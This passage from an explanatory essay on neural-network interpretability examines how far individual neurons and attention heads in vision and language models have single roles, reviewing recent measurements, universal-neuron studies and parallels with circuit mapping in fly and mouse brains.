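The second example was a circuit in InceptionV1, where the signal from a car-detecting neuron seems to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. *Zoom In* presented this as superposition, with "car" stored across the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neurons read that combination. In Leiphone's account, he traced and cut the connections and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, including cars seen from the front, and that their signal then goes on to both car and dog circuits. Cammarata adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published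 example.

Cammarata also tried to force superposition. He shrank one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. That layer has no residual stream to carry information around it, so everything had to pass through the ten neurons. According to Leiphone, all ten were interpretable, but each responded to a broader range of features. For example, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

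The experiment is good evidence that a crowded layer can merge related features. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because the toy model predicts overlap only for rare features, and nearly every photograph contains curves. A better test would shrink a layer that represents many rare, unrelated features, such as the names of people and towns in a language model.

Much of InceptionV1's reputation for messiness came from its last layer, where the early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since adopted for reasons other than interpretability. In the retrained model, Cammarata judged 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. Both versions have uniform neurons, so uniformity doesn't explain why the old layer was confusing.

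### Counting jobs in a language model

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The gated neurons in models like Qwen can output both, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions, so Cammarata counts them separately. A neuron with two clean poles may therefore still have two jobs. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of being clean, 81% of neurons would have two clean poles. The model has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore about 3.2 million poles, so 2 to 4% of its poles is about 65,000 to 130,000.

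Earlier figures were much lower. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had a language model write explanations of neurons, and by its most generous measure about 1.7% were interpretable. That same year, Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. But those teams used different models, tools and standards from the later work, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement.

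The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to things such as MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Counting weak responses gives more jobs per neuron, while grouping related things together gives fewer. Cammarata acknowledges this and describes the figure as a rough indication rather than a precise one.

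He attributes the leftover mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training as a branch grows twigs. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In Leiphone's example from an image model, a neuron for rapeseed flowers extended to yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually broccoli.

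People can invent a chain like this between almost any two things, so examining the finished neuron can't confirm the explanation. But if researchers save copies of the network during training, they can check whether the "diy" stage came before "do it yourself". Cammarata reports that the pattern holds wherever he has watched neurons grow. Even with that history, the neuron still responds to broccoli, so anyone who sees it fire has to work out whether the picture shows a flower or a vegetable.

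### Strong firings and short descriptions

Nearly four weeks after the essay, Goodfire published measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many alternative MLPs.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero and measured the loss, the model's average prediction error. The loss was 2.9% higher than in the intact model. If it started at 2.0, for example, it would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 94% of the probability it gave before. Bushnaq's warning about small-looking rises also applies here.

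inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, looked more closely at that figure. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, but they left alone a further "shared" expert that processes every token. Once the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. A different rule, which ranks all the active neurons together, gets the share down to 12% for the same rise in loss.

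The same post extends the test to 23 open models. In every family of ordinary (dense) models, the larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3. But the number of neurons they need goes up:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
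| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For a person trying to follow a computation, the number of neurons used matters most. The largest Gemma 3 model uses 286,000 for a single token, and reading through them at one second each would take 79 hours. A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer, since many of these neurons will be doing other things, but the sparsity figure doesn't identify the relevant ones.

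Next, Tigges and colleagues asked how many roles each neuron has. For each of a neuron's strong firings, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones used it, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Defining a job this way is stricter than judging whether a list of examples looks coherent, because two uses count as the same only if they involve similar connections in the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

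Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways. In the detection test, a language model reads a description and judges whether the neuron will fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when it had to tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text. If half the passages were random, guessing would score 50%. But random text makes the test easy. The description "American states" would score well for the Colorado neuron because few random passages mention any state. Only passages about other states, such as Utah or Kansas, would show that the description is too broad.

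The simulation test is more demanding. Researchers switch the neuron off, which does some damage to the model's predictions, and then feed in activations that a language model has guessed token by token from the description. The score is the share of the repairable damage that the guesses repair, and it averaged 73%. If switching a neuron off did 100 units of damage and at most 80 could be repaired, that score would mean the guesses repaired about 58. A useless description would score around zero. This result applies only to strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from these, in roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range.

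In the third test, a model used the description to write text meant to activate the neuron, and this text produced stronger responses than any in a collection of ten billion tokens. I would consider this the most persuasive of the three tests, but there is no guarantee that the new text resembles the input the neuron's network normally receives.

### What a neuron adds to the model

Both Goodfire pieces are mostly about what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what a neuron outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Whenever an MLP neuron is active, it adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may therefore still make one consistent contribution.

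One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output the word "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if you compare only the topics of the questions. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This measures something different from Cammarata's 90%, because their test counts the John neuron as adding one concept, however many unrelated questions have "John" as the answer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons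 generally represented related concepts.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether the neurons are useful. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. These comparisons are more informative than a score for how interpretable a neuron looks, because a mistaken description would probably have led to a poor detector.

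A year before the Goodfire essay, Arora and colleagues at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce made a related case. They found sparse neuron circuits by using the neurons' activations after the nonlinearity, rather than the MLP's output to the residual stream. Their claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a small circuit for one task doesn't require every neuron in it to have a single job.

Superposition may still exist elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise and partly because the stream needs compression more. GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons all write to the same 12,288 dimensions, which is 384 neurons per dimension. If Linsefors is right, the pentagon is a reasonable model of the stream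 but not of the neurons.

### How much the new results explain

The essay drew both praise and strong objections. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Potts was speaking in October, before Goodfire published its measurements, and Cammarata had himself called the essay a working hypothesis. The measurements are a better answer to the objection that the essay is a hunch than to the objection that it makes the problems no easier.

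Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His estimate can be right even if 90% of poles have one main job, because describing neurons individually doesn't explain how they work together. At 20 words per neuron, such descriptions would run to about 33 million words for Qwen3-32B.

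The simulation test replaces only one neuron while the rest of the model runs normally. Replacing all of them at once would be much closer to the engineer's standard of swapping a part for a synthetic one, but small errors in each layer could add up and break the model. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.

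The descriptions may also hold for only some texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) proposes trying them on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. People want interpretability largely for unexpected behaviour, so a description that works on ordinary text may fail where they need it most. testingthewaters suggests that, at minimum, an explanation should help you predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would.

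### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Brains also have neurons that, like the cat-and-car neuron, respond to more than one thing. Neurons with mixed selectivity respond to a combination of task variables, such as which object an animal saw and what it has to do next. They are common in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and working memory.

Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, argued that the mixing is useful. Take two variables, s and t, each either 1 or −1, and a later neuron that has to report whether they match. If one neuron carries s and another carries t, no weighted sum of the two gives the answer. Adding a neuron that carries s + t doesn't help, since that is only another weighted sum. But a neuron that carries n = ReLU(s + t) makes it possible:

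match = 2n − s − t − 1

The mixed neuron's output equals 1 when s and t are the same and −1 when they differ. There are 16 possible yes-or-no questions about the four combinations of s and t. A weighted sum of the two pure neurons, followed by a threshold, can answer 14 of them. Including the mixed neuron in the sum makes it possible to answer all 16.

Rigotti and colleagues tested the idea on recordings from monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. When the monkeys answered correctly, their neurons' activity could be used to answer a very large number of such questions. When they made mistakes, the activity still showed which objects they had seen, but much of the nonlinear mixing was gone. This suggests that the mixtures are part of how the monkeys do the task, but it is only a correlation. Something else, such as a lapse of attention, could have caused both the errors and the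 change in activity.

This explanation differs from superposition because mixing here makes answers easier to read out, even if there are plenty of neurons. In the pentagon, mixing saves space but causes errors. A researcher who separated n back into s and t would remove what the circuit computes. The same may be true of some polysemantic artificial neurons, which is a reason to look at how later neurons use them, as Tigges and colleagues did, before trying to separate what they mix.

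A neuron can belong to a well-defined cell type and still respond to more than one feature. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives dopamine neurons as an example of this mixed selectivity, because they respond both to how valuable a stimulus is and to how much it stands out.

Ba and colleagues separated the two with a method called DUNL, which is itself a kind of sparse autoencoder. It describes a neuron's average activity as a sum of short response shapes, each starting at a particular moment and scaled by a particular amount:

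activity(t) = Σ aₖ·hₖ(t − tₖ)

Here hₖ is the shape of a response, tₖ is when it starts and aₖ is its size. The method favours explanations with few responses, much as λ does in an autoencoder for a language model. It works on one neuron in a single trial, so it doesn't average away the differences between trials. But a person still has to decide that one shape means "value" and another means "salience", and Ba asks whether such components are the true ones.

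The brain has thousands of cell types, but neuroscientists also find neurons with mixed roles and use similar tools to separate those roles. Making artificial units more varied therefore probably wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Uniformity also doesn't seem to make mixing inevitable, since many of the identical units in recent language models have turned out to have one main role.

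## Do trained networks develop types of unit of their own?

Before training, the neurons in a layer differ only in their random starting weights. By the end of training, many have one main role, and some of these roles recur within a network and across networks. Researchers may therefore still have to catalogue types of neuron.

The random start is essential. Suppose a network computes y = v₁f(w₁x) + v₂f(w₂x), and training reduces the error ½(y − t)², where t is the right answer. One training step changes the first neuron's incoming weight by

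Δw₁ = −η(y − t)·v₁·f′(w₁x)·x

where η is the step size and f′ is the slope of f. The second neuron follows the same formula with v₂ and w₂. If the two neurons start with equal weights, every step changes them equally and they stay identical forever. If they start slightly apart, they receive different changes and can take on different jobs.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

Layer 3b of InceptionV1, Google's image-recognition network, contains ten neurons that detect curves. The network developed them while being trained only to sort photographs into categories. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months checking this description in *Curve Detectors*, concentrating on neuron 379.

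Images optimised to excite the neuron always contained curves, even when the method rewarded variety. But optimised images show only what excites a neuron most, so the team also looked at photographs. The neuron fired in about 11% of cases, and many of the photographs that excited it most showed clocks. To check whether it was a clock detector, the team multiplied each earlier neuron's activation by its weight to get its contribution, then turned the contributions back into pictures. These showed that the neuron was responding to the curves in the photographs.

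Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. Nearly all the images that produced the strongest responses showed curves. Weak responses are far more common, though, and when the team weighted images by their contribution to the neuron's total output, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. Many of the other images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, partly because looking at hundreds of curves had left afterimages. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise, which is plausible, but the neuron might also have a minor second function.

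Drawings allowed more precise tests. Some simple drawn curves raised neuron 379's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Sharp angles excited it less, but its response grew as the team rounded them off. As they rotated an image, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the next detector in the family started. Tiny changes to a drawing could also alter the response a lot, so orientation and radius don't fully explain the neuron's behavior.

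Even spacing would put the ten detectors' preferred orientations 36 degrees apart, but they have two large gaps between them. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used sparse autoencoders to reveal additional detectors, some of which also fit into gaps between the neurons' preferred orientations.

### Reading the weights and building a copy

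All these tests stimulate the neuron and record its response, much as a neuroscientist would. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, also examine the weights that produce this response. Layer 3a contains simpler curve detectors, and the weights from one of these to a detector in 3b form a small grid, with one weight for each position in the image. The positive weights trace out the curve when the two detectors have the same orientation, while the weights along the curve are negative when the orientations are opposite.

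In a simplified version, the later neuron takes input from five positions along an arc. At each position, it has a weight of 1 for the early detector that matches the arc and −1 for the early detector of the opposite curve. Its bias is −3. A complete matching arc gives 5 − 3 = 2. A line that matches at only one position gives 1 − 3 = −2, and an arc that bends the other way gives −5 − 3 = −8. ReLU turns both into 0. The real network also has many smaller weights, and Olah and colleagues don't know what all of them do.

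If this account is right, someone should be able to set the weights by hand, without training. Olah did this using the team's understanding of the circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the hand-built neurons with the originals on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the copy has about 50,000 parameters and Olah set them without looking at the original network, so the match is strong evidence that the explanation captures the main algorithm. However, the copy doesn't handle colours and textures as the original does.

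One person could set 50,000 parameters because most of them repeat. The weights for a curve at one orientation are roughly a rotated version of the weights for another, and the lines and edges that feed into the curves repeat in the same way. Shah estimates that this repetition cuts the amount to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of 1,000 parameters.

Trained networks often contain families of neurons that detect the same thing at different angles, sizes or colours. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes these families, along with mirror-image pairs such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right. This resembles weight tying, except that the network learned the copies, so they are approximate and some members of a family may be missing. The team also built a network that forced half its neurons to come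 in 16 exact rotations. It classified images very badly (they hadn't tuned it), but it again learned curve detectors.

### Attention heads with recurring jobs

The best-known learned type in language models is the induction head, which is an attention head rather than a neuron. It continues a pattern that has appeared earlier in the text. For example, a text might read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". In an earlier layer, a "previous-token" head adds information about the preceding word to each word's vector, so the vector for "sat" includes the information that "cat" came just before. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "sat" and makes the model more likely to output it next.

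Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by two tests on a repeated sequence of random tokens. When a token recurs, the head must attend to the token that followed it last time, and its output must make that token more likely as the next prediction. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot pass by having memorised common phrases.

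Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, at the same time as the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads could form sooner, the improvement also came sooner. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced the ability to use earlier text. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and the team hypothesized that induction heads account for most of this ability.

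*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tests whether induction heads or function-vector heads contribute more to in-context learning. Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find them, the researchers gave a model ten examples of a task, with the answers shuffled so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's score is how much this replacement raises the probability of the right answer.

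Researchers labelled the top 2% of attention heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models no head had both labels, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. Yet the function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two types are less separate than the labels suggest. At least in models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did about as little damage to learning from examples as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did much more damage.

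Much of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from the teams' different measures. Olsson and colleagues compared prediction errors at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and by that measure induction heads still matter more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, but no induction heads had been function-vector heads.

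Researchers are still reporting new types of attention head. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) lists induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads, and proposes another type that checks whether a token has appeared before without predicting what comes next. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "universal heads" at similar positions in Llama models and two Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer. Without them, a model working on a maths problem may repeat one sentence of its reasoning over and over.

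### Neurons that reappear in a second network

A type is more convincing if it forms again when training starts from different random weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this on five GPT2-medium models trained on the same data from different starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through all five models. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated with it most closely.

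Some correlation is inevitable with so many candidates. As a baseline, the team mixed the neurons of each layer together at random, roughly as a rotation would, and searched the mixtures for the best match as well. A neuron's excess correlation is

excess = average over the other models of (best real match − best mixed match)

For example, a neuron that averages 0.8 with its real matches and 0.2 with the mixtures has an excess of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons, or 1.3%, qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT2-small, at 4.2%.

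The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. Many respond to a single word or part of a word. For example, 18 of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds most to the letter itself and less to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token, a position in the text, a grammatical feature or a topic. Many were near-duplicates, including 105 neurons for the start of a text.

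Some types are easier to recognise from their output. One neuron in the last layer makes the model less certain while hardly favouring any word over another. It adds a large vector to the residual stream, and the normalisation step that follows shrinks the whole stream, which brings the words' scores closer together. If two words have scores of 3 and 1, the model gives the first a probability of 88%. Halving the scores lowers that to 73% without changing which word is ahead. The team found the same kind of neuron in GPT2-small.

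Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT2-small models through training, comparing them in pairs. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% at three-quarters, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage still were at the next. They also report that silencing all the universal neurons changed a model's predictions substantially, while silencing all the others, about 35,000 of its 37,000 MLP neurons, changed them very little. That last result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. In separate tests, Google's Gemma 3 models needed between a fifth and two-fifths of their neurons for every token.

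The share of neurons that qualify also depends on the threshold, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge has no principled basis. In Nandan and colleagues' models at the last stage, 11.3% of neurons qualified at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6.

### When a task needs more than one population

Recurrent networks, which feed their units' activity back into the network at every time step, show more directly why units specialise. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained each network on 20 tasks involving memory, decisions and categories, like those neuroscientists give to monkeys. They measured how much each unit's activity varied during each task, then grouped units with similar profiles. The units formed clusters, and silencing a cluster mainly harmed performance on the tasks that used it.

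The clusters depended on the type of unit and the training method. Networks whose units could have negative outputs formed fewer clusters, which fits Whittington and Dorrell's argument that neurons represent variables separately because firing rates can't be negative. Networks that learned the tasks one at a time, using a method that protects old skills, developed more mixed units, similar to those recorded in the prefrontal cortex.

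Clusters can form without being necessary. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2022, *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics*) tested whether the clusters were necessary. They trained networks with wiring restricted so that a few numbers describe each unit's connections, making each unit a point in a space with few dimensions. They then fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to all the points and drew new units from it. If the new network still did the task, distinct populations weren't necessary in the original.

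Redrawn networks could still make a simple perceptual decision, compare two remembered values or combine evidence from two senses. They failed when they had to report one of two signals depending on context, or judge whether two stimuli separated by a delay were the same. For those tasks, the researchers had to fit several clouds and draw units from each.

A simplified version of the context task shows why. Signals A and B both reach the network, and a context cue changes the units' gain g, which is how strongly they respond to a change in input. With one population, the effects of the signals on the output are

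A: g·a and B: g·b

where a and b depend on the wiring. Changing g strengthens or weakens both signals together, so the cue can't favour one of them. With two populations, the effects are

A: g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ and B: g₁b₁ + g₂b₂

If the first population carries only A and the second only B (a₁ = b₂ = 1, a₂ = b₁ = 0), a cue that sets g₁ to 1 and g₂ to 0.1 makes A ten times as influential as B. All the units still follow the same rule, and they belong to different populations only because of their connections.

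### How learned types compare with cell types

The most obvious difference is that cell types have an independent marker. A researcher can identify a D1 cell in the striatum by its genes before finding out what it responds to. An artificial neuron has no comparable label, although its layer is a clue, since GPT-2's single-word neurons are mostly in the first two layers. Gurnee and colleagues could also recognise neurons that promote or suppress groups of words from their output weights alone. But those weights are part of what the neuron does, so they are more like a cell's wiring than its genes.

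Learned types also seem to recur less reliably across networks than cell types do across brains. About 99% of the neurons in one mapped fly brain closely matched a neuron in another, compared with 1 to 5% of neurons in the GPT-2 models. The comparison is rough because the fly researchers matched shape and wiring, while Gurnee and colleagues matched activity and set a high threshold for a match. Types in the early layers of vision models seem to recur more reliably. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every serious vision model they examined, but in 2020 they called their evidence for universality anecdotal.

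Later work supports the weaker claim that the clearest units are the most likely to recur. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) scored how consistently each unit responds to one kind of thing. In all 12 pairings of four vision models, units with higher scores tended to have better matches in the other network. The tendency was weaker in three language models. It also held between two macaques, with 58 and 110 recorded neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched neurons between Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, which come from different developers.

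Some features that recur across artificial networks resemble those in animal brains. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* showed a trained network 362 shapes from an experiment on monkeys, and found units whose preference for curvature approached that of neurons in V4, part of the visual cortex. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) looked at patterns of activity across many units. The more widely 162 trained models shared a pattern, the better it predicted activity in macaque visual cortex (a correlation of 0.74). For patterns shared by untrained networks, the correlation was 0.06, so architecture and images alone don't explain the resemblance.

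The boundaries between types aren't always sharp, in brains or in networks. Excitatory neurons in the mouse cortex often form a continuum. In GPT2-small, slightly lowering the threshold for universal neurons roughly doubles their number, and slightly raising it cuts the number by more than half. One apparent curve detector in InceptionV1's layer 4a turned out to respond to the rims of cups and pans, and Cammarata and colleagues accept that calling it a curve detector or an object detector is a judgement call. The outputs of the "symbolic induction heads" in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also qualify as function vectors. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) grouped the 20 heads in each model that best matched human brain signals and got anywhere from 3 to 13 clusters.

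Using features instead of neurons as the units doesn't settle where one unit ends and another begins. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Those with 512 features shared 91.8% of them, but those with 32,768 shared only 54.5%.

A learned label can predict more about a unit's function than a genetic one. "D1 cell" suggests that a neuron promotes an action, but not which action. "Curve detector" specifies the input and orientation, and correctly suggests that circle and spiral detectors will use the neuron's output. This advantage is partly built in, because researchers chose the label after seeing the response. A fairer test is whether the label predicts something they hadn't used to define it. "Induction head" passes this test for the prediction of long texts but, at least in the larger models, largely fails it for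 learning from examples.

### Does the missing marker matter?

Each neuron in a network has a fixed number, so researchers don't need a marker to find it again in the same network. A unit's type can change during training, as happened with some induction heads, but it is fairly stable in a finished model. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) profiled how each head in 67 models attends to text. In one model, the heads' profiles were almost the same on two halves of a set of documents (a correlation of 0.99). The correlation between models with different architectures was 0.37.

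Finding the same type in another network takes more work. Comparing every neuron in one GPT2-medium model with every neuron in another requires 9.7 billion correlations, and for two networks the size of GPT-3 it would take about 22 trillion. Searching only layers at a similar depth, where the best match usually is, would reduce this number. Models that divide text into different tokens are also awkward to compare. These difficulties are mostly computational, whereas a neuroscientist without a marker may have no way to find the cell at all.

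A marker also guards against circular reasoning. If "curve detector" means only that a neuron responds to curves, the label can't explain the response. Types defined by a single test can also be false, like the microprocessor's "Donkey Kong" transistors. In a network, the weights provide a separate check, and the curve detectors passed it. But as Olah points out, a weight means little until a researcher knows what the neurons at both ends represent. The curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, so the team could trace every step back to the image. Deep in a language model, the check depends on a long chain of earlier labels, any of which could be wrong.

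A marker would help only with types that recur. If most of GPT-2's neurons have no close counterpart in another training run, researchers could not use a marker to match them across runs, and would still have to study such neurons from scratch in each new model.

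## What does the record of mapping animal circuits predict for artificial networks?

Neuroscientists were naming cell types and tracing connections long before anyone did the same for artificial networks. They still can't explain most of what a brain does, but for a few circuits they can say what the circuit computes, which cells do it and what happens when someone interferes with them. These cases show what a good explanation has required so far, so they give us some basis for predicting what researchers will manage to explain in a language model.

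### The fly's compass

A fly can keep track of which way it is facing, even in the dark. The explanation began with research on rats, whose brains contain cells that each fire when the animal faces a particular direction. In 1995 and 1996, theorists proposed that such cells could form a *ring attractor*, a network that stores a direction as a patch of activity on a ring of neurons.

A toy version has eight neurons, for headings 45 degrees apart. Each neuron gets a constant drive of 2, and every neuron except itself and its two neighbours inhibits it:

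activity = ReLU(2 − total activity of the five non-neighbours)

Suppose three adjacent neurons have activities of 1, 2 and 1, and the rest are silent. The middle neuron has no active non-neighbours, so it stays at 2. The two side neurons aren't neighbours, so each inhibits the other by 1 and stays at 2 − 1 = 1. The next neuron along gets 2 − 3, which ReLU turns into 0. This patch of activity, called a bump, therefore persists without any outside signal. Activities of 1.5, 2 and 0.5 also persist, so the ring can store headings that lie between two neurons. Two full bumps can't coexist, because each would inhibit the middle of the other by 4. If a turn briefly gives the neurons on one side extra drive, the bump moves that way and stays there.

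For about 20 years, nobody knew whether any brain worked like this. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) notes that scientists still had no definitive evidence of where such a ring might be in a rat. In the fly, the ring turned out to be easy to see. *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (Seelig and Jayaraman, 2015) describes recordings from flies walking on a ball in a virtual-reality arena. The recorded neurons have dendrites that fill a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. Their activity tracked the fly's heading, based on landmarks when the fly could see them and on its own movements when it couldn't.

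Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested whether these neurons only display a heading that other cells compute. They used laser light to create an artificial bump at another point on the ring, and the original bump faded. When they switched the laser off, the artificial bump settled at a natural size and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. The neurons therefore help to store the heading.

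Kim and colleagues also compared two versions of the theory that explained the basic behaviour equally well. In the "global" version, connection strength varies smoothly with distance around the whole ring, so making the bump jump 180 degrees should take more light than making it jump 90. In the "local" version, excitation reaches only nearby neurons and inhibition is the same everywhere, so both jumps should take the same amount of light. The flies showed no significant difference. This result alone would be weak evidence, because a small experiment can miss a real difference, but the amount of input needed for a jump also matched the local version.

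*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, 2017) explained how turning moves the bump. A second group of neurons, the P-EN cells, receives the heading from the compass neurons and sends it back to the ring shifted slightly to one side. Half of these cells shift it clockwise and become more active when the fly turns one way, and the other half shift it counterclockwise and become more active when the fly turns the other way. Blocking the output of the P-EN cells disturbed the activity of the compass neurons, as expected if P-EN cells move the bump.

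Most models of the circuit still relied on guesses about which cells connect to which. In *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021) mapped the roughly 3,000 neurons of the surrounding region and found a network resembling the ring attractors that theorists had proposed. The map doesn't show electrical junctions or connections made by neuropeptides, so it can't rule out further mechanisms.

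Researchers have since connected the compass to behaviour. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes stimulating P-EN cells while a fly walked steadily in one direction. The bump jumped, as if the fly had been knocked off course, and the fly typically turned to compensate. In 40% of trials, the turn brought the bump back to where it started.

### Motion in the retina

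Research on the retina followed a similar course over a longer period. Some of the cells that send the retina's output to the brain fire when something moves in one direction but not when it moves in the opposite direction. In 1965, Horace Barlow and William Levick concluded from recordings in rabbits that inhibition cancels the response to motion in the opposite direction. Researchers later traced the inhibition to starburst amacrine cells, whose branches spread out in all directions. When they killed these cells with a toxin, the retina lost its direction selectivity.

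In 2011, Kevin Briggman and colleagues recorded the responses of cells in a piece of mouse retina, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue with an electron microscope. Each branch of a starburst cell responds best to motion from the cell's centre towards the branch's tip. Output cells that prefer one direction of motion received most of their starburst synapses from branches pointing the opposite way, so motion in that opposite direction inhibits them most strongly.

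### What the successes share

For both the compass and the retina, researchers could describe the circuit's task in a sentence before they knew how the circuit performed it. Each circuit repeats one small arrangement, around the ring or across the retina, so an explanation of one part covers the rest. Researchers had a theory before they had the wiring diagram, by about 25 years for the compass and 46 for the retina, so they knew which connections to look for. They also intervened on particular cells and checked whether the results fitted the theory.

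Unit uniformity isn't on this list. The compass depends on several types of neuron with different jobs, and researchers used the genetic differences between those types to make only the compass neurons respond to light. The toxin experiment also worked because starburst cells differ from their neighbours. If the cells in each circuit had been alike, both experiments would have been much harder.

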